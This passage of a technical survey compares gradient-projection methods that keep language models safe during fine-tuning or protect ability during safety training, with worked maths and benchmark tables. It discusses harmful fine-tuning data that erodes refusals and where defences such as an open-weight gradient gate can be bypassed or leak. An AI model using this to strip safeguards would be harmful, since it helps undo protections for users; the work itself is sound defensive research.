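| (1, −1), in the unused direction | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1), partly in the unused direction | 0 | −1 |

The second row gives reason to hope that a few hundred prompts can protect a model's behaviour on other prompts. The third shows that the layer can still learn at full speed from some inputs. In the last row, the projection changes the output for an input that the original update would have left unchanged. If that input came from a harmful prompt that nobody recorded, the projection could make the model's behaviour on that prompt worse.

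The argument extends to a whole model if each layer that changes has its own K and P. The first such layer still gives the same outputs for the recorded prompts, so the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on to the end. But this covers only the recorded inputs. If K comes from the prompts alone, the model's prediction for the first word of its reply stays the same. Once written, that word produces inputs that are not in K.

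There may also be no unused directions left. A few hundred prompts, each many words long, can easily give more than 4,096 inputs, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gradient Immunity* that the exact null space may disappear as harmful examples accumulate. A practical method then has to treat small eigenvalues as zero, which makes DK small but not exactly zero. This may do little harm in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that the inputs from safety examples are concentrated in relatively few directions.

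### Projecting at every step

GuardSpace, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, follows this derivation closely. It estimates P from 520 prompts in the public dataset RealToxicityPrompts. Because P is part of the low-rank update BAP, the Adam optimizer can't undo the projection.

GuardSpace also derives the adapter's starting values from W, whereas ordinary LoRA starts with BA = 0. It multiplies W by C, which magnifies the parts of W that harmful prompts use most, and splits the product into components ranked by singular value. The 128 components that matter least for those prompts become the starting values of B and A. The rest of W stays frozen, with a correction that keeps the model's outputs unchanged before training begins.

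The main baseline was AsFT, which uses a penalty instead of a projector. It takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of one without safety training as a safe direction, and penalises changes perpendicular to it. The following results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Method | Unsafe replies, harmless training data | Unsafe replies, one fifth of data harmful | Maths accuracy, harmless training data |
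|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8% | 60.0% | 24.6% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 20.8% | 23.2% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 2.4% | 26.0% |

On harmless data, AsFT and GuardSpace were about equally safe. Nearly all the safety scores are multiples of 0.4 percentage points, which would fit a test of 250 prompts, so the gap between 2.4% and 2.8% may come from a single reply. GuardSpace was safer when the data contained harmful examples. Its projector remained effective, while a soft penalty like AsFT's becomes less effective as the pressure on it grows, as weights do in a robot controller. The two methods also estimate what to protect differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strictness.

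An ablation gives clearer evidence for the projector. When a tenth of the data was harmful, 3.6% of replies were unsafe under the full method. Starting the adapter at zero raised this to 5.2%, and removing the projector raised it to 52%. When the projector was built from only 120 prompts, nearly a quarter of replies were unsafe, but with more than about 220 the share settled at 4 to 6%.

The maths results were similar for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, again with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. GuardSpace kept unsafe replies to 3.2% on Qwen and 2.8% on Gemma, compared with 30% and 50% for ordinary LoRA. Its accuracy was within a point of LoRA's on Qwen and slightly higher on Gemma, but every method in the comparison left Gemma less accurate than it was before fine-tuning.

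SaLoRA is an older method related to GuardSpace. According to *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), it computes a safety direction in advance and projects that direction out of the gradient at every step. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that harmless fine-tuning with SaLoRA raised the small Llama model's refusal rate to 99%, compared with 95% for ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA helped only a little when a small part of the training data was openly harmful.

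Kim, Won and colleagues got less favourable results even with harmless data. They measured how often a model failed to refuse harmful requests, averaged over plain requests and several kinds of disguised ones. After training on maths, SaLoRA did better than ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-13B (17.8% compared with 21.6%) and Gemma-2-9B, but slightly worse on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After training on medical questions, it did much worse than LoRA on Llama-2-7B (25% compared with 16%). They don't explain these failures. Possible causes include the side effect in the last row of the small example and a poor estimate of the protected directions.

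Results for a baseline also depend on who runs it. In the GuardSpace experiments, AsFT lowered maths accuracy by 1.4 points on harmless data. On the larger Llama-2-13B, Kim, Won and colleagues measured 28.4% for AsFT and 48.6% for ordinary LoRA, a drop of about 20 points. GuardSpace's developers produced the GuardSpace figures themselves, so an independent test would be more useful than another benchmark from the same group.

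WSR-Tune, a method from Kim, Won and colleagues, freezes part of each weight matrix instead of projecting the whole update. It rotates the layer's coordinates to line up with the inputs that harmful prompts and refusals produce, then freezes the 10% of coefficients that affect refusals most. In effect, each row of the matrix gets its own projector, so the method can protect different directions for different outputs of a layer. On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on maths, freezing important weights without the rotation cut the failure rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, and adding the rotation cut it to 6.9%. Maths accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%.

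### Editing activations

SAGE (Safety-Aware Gated Editing), described in *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation*, freezes all the model's weights. It instead learns small edits to the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and applies them whenever the model runs. Some edits add to an activation and others scale it, and learned gates control them. Earlier research suggests that refusal depends on a few directions among the activations, so SAGE first estimates these directions and then allows only edits perpendicular to them.

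The calculation is the same as for the arm with the brush. With a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8), projection changes an edit of (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The projected edit doesn't change the activation's component along the refusal direction, which signals a refusal.

GuardSpace protects everything a layer does, but only for inputs similar to the recorded ones. SAGE works for every input but protects only one feature of the activations, so it depends on having found the right feature. Its protection also applies only at the point of the edit. Later layers combine activations nonlinearly, so an edit perpendicular to the refusal direction in one layer can still affect refusal.

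In tests, SAGE adapted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to two question sets, ARC (school science) and BoolQ (yes or no), using little training data. The adapted model reached competitive accuracy and complied with fewer harmful requests on three safety benchmarks than models adapted by standard fine-tuning or by activation editing without the constraint. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* reports that accuracy also remained competitive on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. SAGE leaves the original weights unchanged, so an operator can restore the original model exactly by removing the edits.

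### Projecting only when gradients conflict

GuardSpace, SaLoRA and SAGE apply their constraint whether or not an update would harm safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeGrad, which intervenes only when the gradients for the user's task and for safety conflict. At each step it computes both gradients and, if their dot product is negative, corrects the task gradient with LPPG-RL's formula for two objectives. Gradient episodic memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced for continual learning in 2017, also uses a one-sided rule.

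SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight ρ that is normally 1. The projection matters most when the task gradient is large. For example, the safety gradient might be (0.6, 0.8) and the task gradient (2, −4), with a step of size 0.01 against the combined gradient.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Change in safety loss | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two gradients | (2.6, −3.2) | +0.01 | −0.18 |
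| SafeGrad | (3.8, −1.6) | −0.01 | −0.14 |

Adding the safety and task gradients with a fixed weight gives safety only soft priority. In this example, a weight of 2 on safety would have been just enough to keep the safety loss constant, but a task gradient twice as large would need a weight of 4. Projection in effect recalculates the weight at every step.

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the main comparisons, between 5% and 25% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, and each defence that needed safety examples received 100. After training on film-review sentiment, an average of 4.2% of the three models' replies to harmful prompts were unsafe with SafeGrad, 49.3% with no defence and 12.6% with the best alternative. Accuracy was 94.4% with SafeGrad and 94.8% without a defence. Mixing safety examples into the training data, a soft method,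 worked about as well as SafeGrad when few examples were harmful but failed as the harmful share grew.

The small loss of accuracy makes sense because projection removes only a small part of the task gradient, the part that to first order does the most damage to safety. Yi and colleagues found that the cosine of the angle between the task and safety gradients was −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Even at −0.16, the task gradient keeps almost 99% of its length after projection.

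On purely harmless data, the average cosine between the safety and task gradients was 0.02, and Yi and colleagues conclude that the two do not conflict. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The average may include many individual steps with a negative cosine, and a finite step can reduce safety through curvature even when the gradients are perpendicular. If the gradients never conflicted, SafeGrad would never project on harmless data, and any protection would have to come from the safety gradient it adds.

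SafeGrad's safety loss measures how far the model's predictions on safety prompts have moved from those of the original model. Before the first step the two models are identical, so the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first update therefore goes through without projection. Like a robot's feedback loop, SafeGrad can respond to drift only after some has occurred, whereas GuardSpace's projector is in place from the start.

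The same loss also lets SafeGrad work with little data. With only 10 safety examples, 4.6% of replies were unsafe, compared with 31.5% when Yi and colleagues trained the model on the text of refusals instead. But the loss requires running a second copy of the model, and memory multiplied by time was almost four times as high for SafeGrad as for ordinary fine-tuning. *SPARD* (2026), which describes a competing defence, lists a 54% increase in training time for SafeGrad on Qwen-2.5-7B.

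Safety-preserving fine-tuning, or SPF, also projects only when gradients conflict, but it protects a whole subspace. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that safety gradients lie in a subspace of few dimensions, while gradients for useful tasks spread over many more. The two kinds of gradient often point in opposing directions, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the damage to safety to this conflict. According to Kim, Won and colleagues, when the gradients conflict, SPF removes every component of the task gradient that lies in the safety subspace.

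An example with three weights shows the difference from SafeGrad. Suppose the safety subspace consists of the first two coordinates, the current safety gradient is (3, 1, 0) and the task gradient is (−1, 2, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the gradients conflict.

- SafeGrad's projection gives (−0.7, 2.1, 2), which is perpendicular to the current safety gradient and keeps nearly all of the task gradient's length.
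- SPF gives (0, 0, 2), which is a third shorter than the task gradient.

If another safety example has the gradient (1, −1, 0), SafeGrad's projected update would raise the loss on that example, because the dot product is −2.8. SPF's update leaves the loss on both examples unchanged to first order. SPF removes more of the task gradient to protect examples outside the current batch.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report in *Safety at One Shot* (2026) that a single example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, they found that the gradient from one general refusal closely matched the gradient from a full batch. In their experiments, SPF maintained performance on the new task and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the training data was meant to do harm. They also prove that SPF converges on the task while the drift in safety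 stays bounded, which is a weaker guarantee than strict priority, since strict priority would allow no drift.

Ponkshe and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2026) challenge the assumption behind all of these methods, that safety occupies a linearly distinct subspace. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found that the subspaces that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour, and that safe and unsafe prompts activate overlapping representations. They conclude that subspace-based defences face fundamental limits.

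Both findings can be true, because a subspace can have few dimensions and still serve several purposes. A defence must then either protect the shared directions, which slows learning, or leave some of them unprotected, which puts safety at risk. The small losses of accuracy in the GuardSpace and SafeGrad experiments suggest that this trade-off can be mild for sentiment, news topics and school maths. A new task that depends more heavily on the shared directions could be much harder to learn.

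SafeGrad and SPF give safety priority by always correcting the task gradient when it conflicts with the safety gradient. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a defence that detects conflicts in the same way but chooses at random which gradient to correct, so neither objective has priority. When it corrects the safety gradient, the task gradient stays unchanged and the update can still raise the safety loss.

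### A gate for open-weight models

All these defences work only if whoever runs the training uses them. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can do so, but one that publishes its weights can't control later training. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed a gate that is published with the model. It sits after the last of the transformer layers, the model's main processing blocks, and lets activations through normally. During training, it stops the gradients of harmful examples from passing back to the earlier layers.

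The gate starts with the same algebra as GuardSpace. The provider collects the activations that harmful examples produce at that point and computes a projector P onto the directions those activations don't use. For a new example with activation h, the gate computes the ratio ‖hP‖/‖h‖, the share of the activation that lies in the unused directions. If the ratio is at or below a threshold, the gate blocks the gradient.

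If (1, 1) is the only harmful activation, the ratio is 0 for (1, 1), 0.11 for the similar activation (1, 0.8) and 0.71 for (1, 0). A threshold of 0.2 would block the first two and pass the third.

The original design uses a "cubic layer" to make the gradient vanish without an explicit rule. The layer multiplies h by the number s = hPhᵀ, and every term of its derivative contains hP, which is zero for the recorded harmful activations. A second layer then undoes the scaling. For h = (1, 0), s is 0.5, so the first layer outputs (0.5, 0) and the second restores (1, 0). But wherever s is above zero, the two layers together return h unchanged, so ordinary differentiation through both would also return the gradient unchanged. In the practical version, the threshold blocks the gradient.

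A projector removes certain directions from every update, whereas the gate accepts or rejects each example's gradient as a whole. An accepted gradient can change the earlier layers in any direction, including ones that matter for safety. The gate therefore does not directly protect against the damage that harmless examples can do, which projection was originally meant to prevent.

The defence also works only if the gate stays in place. Huang and colleagues assume that the provider can protect a small part of the model while users train the rest, and they exclude attacks that remove, bypass or replace that part. With an ordinary open-weight release, users can change every layer. The researchers discuss merging the gate with neighbouring computations to make it harder to remove, but their main experiments keep it fixed.

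In those experiments, on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of harmful data, training on harmful examples left the models' safety scores unchanged in all six cases. For two of the datasets, however, the same 100 examples were used to build the gate and to train the model. For the third, another 100 harmful examples helped set the threshold. A gate that blocks every training example leaves the layers before it with nothing to learn from, so unchanged scores were expected. They confirm that the gate works on known examples but provide little evidence about how it handles new ones.

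The evidence is weaker for harmful examples that weren't used to build the projector. In one case that Huang and colleagues plotted, these examples still tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones, so a suitable threshold can catch many of them. A stricter threshold also blocks more legitimate training. All the harmless examples passed in two of the datasets, but in the third only 79% passed on Qwen and 69% on Llama, so a user with legitimate data could lose nearly a third of it without warning.

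## Which do language-model projection methods put first, safety or capability?

GuardSpace and SafeGrad protect a model's safety while it learns a new task. Several other projection methods are used when training a model to be safer. They protect its general ability and limit safety training to the update directions that remain. Their developers present them as safety techniques, and they usually do make models safer in tests, but they put general ability ahead of safety when the two conflict.

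### The alignment tax

Developers protect capability because safety training can damage it. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, a term that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it on s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering. They trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions, paired either with short refusals or with longer reasoning before each answer.

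| Stage | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then safety training with short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| Then safety training with longer reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training on the short refusals lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. This may be partly because every refusal in the data followed the same brief piece of reasoning, which could have trained the model to reason less on all tasks.

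Researchers disagree about whether the alignment tax is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the evidence is a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, but not to assume that a loss is unavoidable. *The Geometry of Forgetting* uses the term in the opposite sense, for the loss on a new task that comes from respecting alignment constraints, so safety comes first in that usage.

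### Protecting general ability

Null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), presented at ICLR 2026, swaps the objective and the constraint in GuardSpace's problem. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* defines the goal as minimising a safety loss without lowering general performance by more than a tolerance ε.

NSPO runs 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code through the original model and records the inputs K that reach each layer. It builds a projector from K, as GuardSpace does, treating eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as zero, and applies the projector to every safety gradient. Each layer's outputs for these examples therefore stay almost the same.

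The safety training is reinforcement learning. For each of about 11,000 prompts, the model writes several replies, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the better replies more likely. NSPO's developers tested it on seven safety benchmarks and seven of general ability, including these:

| Benchmark | Llama3-8B: before, after | Qwen2.5-7B: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful replies | 7.5%, 0.2% | 13.8%, 0.5% |
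| SORRY-Bench, harmful replies | 34.2%, 16.8% | 41.9%, 19.5% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 75.4%, 76.4% | 81.7%, 82.0% |
| AlpacaEval, following instructions | 96.2%, 93.2% | 94.4%, 94.3% |

W-DOOR, a method without such protection, reduced Qwen's harmful replies on SORRY-Bench further, to 15.0%, but the model's maths accuracy fell to 57.9%.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (February 2026) describes orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which protects the model's loss on general examples instead of its layer outputs. OGPSA computes one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples that test truthfulness, using up to about 200 examples for each. It then removes the component of every safety gradient that lies in the plane spanned by these two gradients. It recomputes the plane every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the kind of training.

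A plane is a very small part of a space with over 7 billion dimensions, so OGPSA rules out far fewer directions than NSPO, but it also protects less. With only the helpfulness gradient, Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. With only the truthfulness gradient, it was 3.2%.

They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation of good replies and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Higher scores are better in every row:

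| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: start, plain training, OGPSA | Llama3.1-8B: start, plain training, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8, 95.5, 97.1 | 56.6, 99.9, 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0, 65.8, 63.6 | 15.8, 59.4, 45.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3, 51.9, 64.0 | 67.3, 43.3, 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 3.3, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 0.3, 3.3 |

On Llama, OGPSA lowered the WildChat safety score by 13.6 points, though two other safety scores rose, and it recovered 14.4 points on IFEval. On Qwen, it restored almost all of the lost ability with little loss of safety.

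OGPSA raised the headline result, the average gain over the starting model, from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This average uses relative changes, so SimpleQA dominates it because its scores are tiny. On Qwen, a 2.5-point difference on SimpleQA contributes 7.5 points of the 8.8-point increase. On Llama, SimpleQA contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole increase. The researchers advise readers to look at the individual scores.

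### How much safety improvement remains

The NSPO paper proves that some step along the projected gradient does not raise the safety loss. If g is the safety gradient and P the projector, the dot product of g with its projection gP is ‖gP‖², which is never negative. A small step of size η therefore lowers the safety loss by about η‖gP‖², compared with η‖g‖² without projection.

A small enough step improves safety unless gP is zero, in which case the loss is "no higher" only because the weights don't move. The theorem covers both cases and sets no minimum for the improvement. OGPSA's developers prove that the projected gradient gives the steepest descent among the permitted directions, but that direction may still barely reduce the loss.

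Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of its safety loss is (0.96, 0.28) and the gradient of its capability loss is (−1, 0). Their dot product is −0.96, so they conflict strongly. Capability-first projection removes the first component of the safety gradient and leaves (0, 0.28). With a step size of 0.01, the changes are:

| Gradient used for the step | Change in safety loss | Change in capability loss |
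|---|---|---|
| Safety, without projection | −0.0100 | +0.0096 |
| Safety, with capability protected | −0.0008 | 0 |
| Capability, with safety protected | 0 | −0.0008 |

Projection removes 92% of the safety improvement. A step size about 13 times as large would restore it to first order, but would move the weights 3.6 times as far as the unprojected step. With a safety gradient of (1, 0), no step size would restore any of it.

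*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a general formula for the largest safety gain possible without reducing capability when the model's internal representation may move a distance B. The gain is B√(1 − τ), where τ is the squared length of the part of a unit safety direction that lies in the capability subspace. In the example, τ is about 0.92, so 28% of the possible gain remains. The figure in the table is only 8% because projection also shortens the step, whereas the formula compares steps of equal length.

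In NSPO's experiments, increasing the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 improved general ability but tended to reduce safety, because more examples leave fewer unused directions. Lowering the threshold for unused directions had the same effect. NSPO still did better than the usual soft alternative, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without projection or penalty, training made the model safe but damaged its general ability. The penalty preserved more ability but lost much of the safety gain, while NSPO largely kept both.

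Like a robot's null-space projector, NSPO and OGPSA remove the protected component even when it would help both objectives. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by projecting only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict. They acknowledge that a severe conflict can "heavily truncate the safety gradient", so they select the reasoning examples that conflict with it least. This keeps more of the safety gradient but gives the least protection to the reasoning skills that conflict most with safety.

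SAVeR² projects the safety gradient to protect reasoning from safety training, but it adds the reasoning gradient without projecting it, so reasoning training can still raise the safety loss. In the two-weight example, the two gradients sum to (−1, 0.28), and a step of size 0.01 would raise the safety loss by 0.0088.

Such severe conflict may be uncommon in practice. When Sun and colleagues left out the reasoning protection on a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 68.7 instead of 78.0 for safe reasoning and 90.6 instead of 93.1 for maths, so protecting reasoning went with better safety as well. They describe the method as effectively eliminating the tax, but the same model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 after training with the full method.

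### Steering the model as it writes

*DNAlign*, published in October 2026, applies the same priority without changing the model's weights. For each new word, it uses a small network trained on human preferences to search for a small signal to add to the model's activations. Before adding the signal, it removes the signal's components along the main directions of the activations for neutral prompts.

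DNAlign raised the average reward-model score of Vicuna-7B's replies from 0.14 to 1.23 on HH-RLHF, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.96. The score reflects helpfulness as well as safety, so it doesn't show how many replies were unsafe. With DNAlign, Qwen-7B took 2.4 times as long as normal to generate replies to single prompts and 18% longer in batches of ten.

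DNAlign's projection protects ability less firmly than NSPO's does. In NSPO, the weight change multiplies an input, and the product is zero for any input in K. DNAlign adds a signal to the activation. If a neutral prompt produces the activation (1, 0), the projector allows the signal (0, 1), and the sum is (1, 1). The component along the neutral direction is unchanged, but the activation is different and can lead to a different next word. *AlphaSteer* (2025) and *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describe methods that calculate the signal by multiplying the activation by a projected matrix, so the signal is close to zero for harmless prompts.

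The projection can also weaken DNAlign's effect on harmful prompts. Its developers assume that harmful content lies outside the neutral directions, but Ponkshe and colleagues found that safe and unsafe prompts activate overlapping representations. Where they overlap, the projector removes part of the safety signal.

### When capability can come first

The order of priority depends on what a method protects, whatever its purpose:

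| Method | What it protects | What gives way in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | Layer outputs for harmful prompts | Learning the new task |
| SafeGrad, SPF | Directions of the safety gradients | Learning the new task |
| NSPO | Layer outputs for general prompts | Safety training |
| OGPSA | Losses on general examples | Safety training |
| SAVeR² | Reasoning, when the gradients conflict | Safety training |
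| DNAlign | Directions that neutral prompts use | Steering towards safe replies |

Putting capability first sacrifices little safety when the two objectives barely overlap. Young calculates that m unrelated capability directions in a d-dimensional space contain, on average, a share m/d of a safety direction's squared length. With 100 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, this share, τ, is about 0.024, and nearly 99% of the possible safety gain remains. Young assumes that the model represents safety and capabilities as linear directions and that training changes the model only slightly. Young proposes measuring the overlap before training so that developers know which abilities safety training will affect.

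Putting capability first can also be reasonable when the model is already safe enough. The Llama3-8B model in the NSPO experiments gave harmful replies to only 1.4% of prompts on AdvBench, another safety benchmark, before the new training. A guarantee of being no less safe than before would be of little use for s1.1-32B, which gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. A developer could still put capability first in each training step for such a model, provided that safety took priority in the release decision through a fixed test the model had to pass.

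Capability shouldn't come first when the capability is itself dangerous. Young suggests that advanced chemistry may draw on some of the same knowledge as the synthesis of dangerous compounds. If so, a larger model wouldn't separate the two, and a projector that protected all of a model's chemistry knowledge would also protect its knowledge of how to make those compounds.

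## Where does a projected weight update match a robot's null-space motion, and where does it differ?

A robot controller can apply the projector P = I − J⁺J to a joint velocity, and a training program can apply it to a weight update. The algebra is the same whether the program protects a model's safety or its general ability. The two systems differ in what J can describe, what sets the step size, and what happens to the step after projection.

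### What one step leaves unchanged

Projection keeps the distance between the arm's brush and the wall constant only to first order, but it keeps a single linear layer's output for an input x exactly constant. Any change D to the weights W with Dx = 0 gives (W + D)x = Wx, however large D is. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this also holds for the sum of many projected steps, as long as the layer's bias stays frozen.

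The layer also has to keep receiving the same input. If changes elsewhere in the network turn x into x + δ, the output changes by

(W + D)(x + δ) − Wx = Wδ + Dδ

If x = (1, 1), D = (4, −4) and δ = (0.05, 0), the projector permits D because Dx = 0, but Dδ is 0.2, four times the shift in the input. This is a derived example, but such input shifts are common. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) project changes to a language model's main weight matrices but leave its word embeddings and normalisation layers free. The same prompt can therefore give the projected layers different inputs as the free parts change.

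The two systems also differ on new inputs. A robot calculates J from the geometry of its arm, so it can find the right J for a posture it has never been in. There is no such formula for the layer inputs that an unrecorded prompt will produce. For the layers that pass image features to a language model, *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) states that a projected step barely changes a layer's output for an old input if that input lies almost entirely in the protected directions.

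A projected update can also protect the wrong directions. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, trained Mistral-7B to classify news, then to judge the sentiment of film reviews, then to extract structured data. In some runs they used OPLoRA, which blocks changes along the directions in which the original weight matrices act most strongly. The block leaked only about two parts in 10¹⁴, but accuracy still fell from 86% to 74% on news and from 93% to 70% on sentiment. The protected directions came from the original weights, before the model had learned either task. Runs that mixed in old examples lost less than two points on each task. Each method had only two runs.

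### A shrinking step instead of a growing one

The standard robot formula inverts J₂N₁ to reach a target speed for task 2. When the two tasks conflict at an angle of 6 degrees, this raises the joint speed almost tenfold. A projected gradient shrinks instead, because gradient descent has no target speed for the loss. It multiplies a direction by a learning rate, so it corresponds to plain projection.

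If a task gradient lies at an angle a to the protected gradient, projection again multiplies its length by sin a and its first-order progress by sin² a. At 6 degrees, about a tenth of the length and 1% of the progress remain. The reduction is the same whether the two gradients point in nearly the same direction or in nearly opposite ones.

These figures come from a derivation. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for its method, GOAL, which trains a model to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. GOAL takes the gradients of those questions and removes the directions that dominate when the model learns to refuse harmful ones. As with NSPO, first-order progress depends on the squared length of the remaining gradient, so learning stalls as that gradient approaches zero, without any large step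 to signal the conflict.

The Adam optimiser changes this because its step size is largely independent of the gradient's overall size. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If projection made every gradient 100 times smaller, the numerator and denominator would both shrink by a factor of 100, and the step would stay the same.

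For example, let the protected row be (1, 1) and the task gradient (1, 0.8), about 6 degrees from it. Projection leaves (0.1, −0.1). Adam's first step keeps only the signs of these components, so it moves the weights along (1, −1), as far as it would without projection. The task loss falls 11% as much as it would without projection, compared with 1.2% for plain gradient descent.

Adam therefore enlarges a small remainder, as the robot's pseudoinverse does, but a weight rarely moves much further than the learning rate in one step, whereas the pseudoinverse's factor of 1/sin a has no upper bound. The enlarged step can still change direction suddenly. If the task gradient shifts from (1, 0.8) to (0.8, 1), the remainder reverses, and Adam's first step would be just as large in the opposite direction. Over a longer run, Adam's averaging gives some protection. If the remainder is mostly noise,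 its average stays close to zero but the average of its square does not, so the step stays small.

*FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for Muon, an optimiser that gives equal strength to every direction present in a matrix update. Muon can strengthen a weak direction, but it can't restore one that has vanished or distinguish a useful weak direction from noise. When the conflict is complete, the projected step is zero with either Muon or Adam, and so is the robot's command.

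### When scaling undoes the projection

Adam's separate scaling of each weight can also undo a projection, as it did in the LPPG-RL example. If the safety row is (1, 1), the projected step (1, −1) leaves the protected quantity unchanged. If Adam then scales the two components by 1 and 0.1, the step becomes (1, −0.1), and the protected quantity changes by 0.9. With equal scales, it would not change. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives a general bound on the change Adam adds, and the bound depends on how unequal the scales are.

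A torque-controlled arm has the same problem, because its inertia turns a torque that looks harmless into an acceleration of the hand. Dynamic consistency solves it by building the inertia matrix into the projector. For Adam, the diagonal matrix D of scales takes the place of M⁻¹, and the condition becomes JDN = 0. The corresponding step, for a task gradient g, is

D(I − Jᵀ(JDJᵀ)⁻¹JD)g

A robot's controller has to account for inertia in advance, because nothing can correct the acceleration between the motor and the arm. A training program can project the step after Adam has scaled it. Adam-NSCL therefore projects last, which makes J times the final step zero whatever the scales are. Adam's scaling matrix D is also known exactly, while a robot has only an estimate of its inertia matrix M.

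Projecting last still has a cost. Keep the same row and scales, and let the task gradient be (1, 2). With a step of size 0.01, the first-order changes are:

| Order of operations | Direction subtracted | Change in protected quantity | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale only | (1, 0.2) | −0.012 | −0.014 |
| Project, then scale | (−0.5, 0.05) | +0.0045 | +0.004 |
| Scale, then project | (0.4, −0.4) | 0 | +0.004 |
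| Projector that includes D | (−0.09, 0.09) | 0 | −0.0009 |

Applying the projection last keeps the protected quantity constant but raises the task loss, which the step was supposed to lower. The projector that includes D also protects the quantity, and to first order it cannot raise the task loss if g is the current gradient. This comparison is derived from the robot formula and is not a published result for Adam.

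*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest published method. It defines perpendicular directions with the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the model's predictions. Some directions change the predictions a great deal and others hardly at all, as *ONG* (2025) explains. Garg and colleagues use only the diagonal of the matrix in practice and report strong results on standard image benchmarks. Their metric comes from the model's predictions, whereas the metric in dynamic consistency comes from the robot's mass.

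Other methods prevent the leak by design. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes a version of Adam that uses one scale for each row of a weight matrix, so a row that starts in the permitted subspace stays in it. Cheng and colleagues run Adam on a short list of coordinates within the permitted subspace and convert the result into weights. Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, write the update as a product UV, fix U as a basis of permitted directions and train only V, so the update stays in the permitted subspace whichever optimiser is used. ATACOM likewise lets a robot's learning agent choose only coordinates in a null space.

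An operation after the projection can still change a layer's outputs for the protected inputs. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, usually shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which shrinks those outputs too unless the program also projects the shrinkage.

### Measurements of the order

Chavan and colleagues tested the order of operations on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They trained it for 60 steps on eight simple facts, such as the capital of France, and measured its loss on four unrelated sentences. The projector protected the strongest 99% of directions on the input and output sides of each matrix.

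| Where the projector acts | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| On the gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| On the gradient and the final step | 0% | 3.28 |
| On the final step only | 0% | 0.13 |

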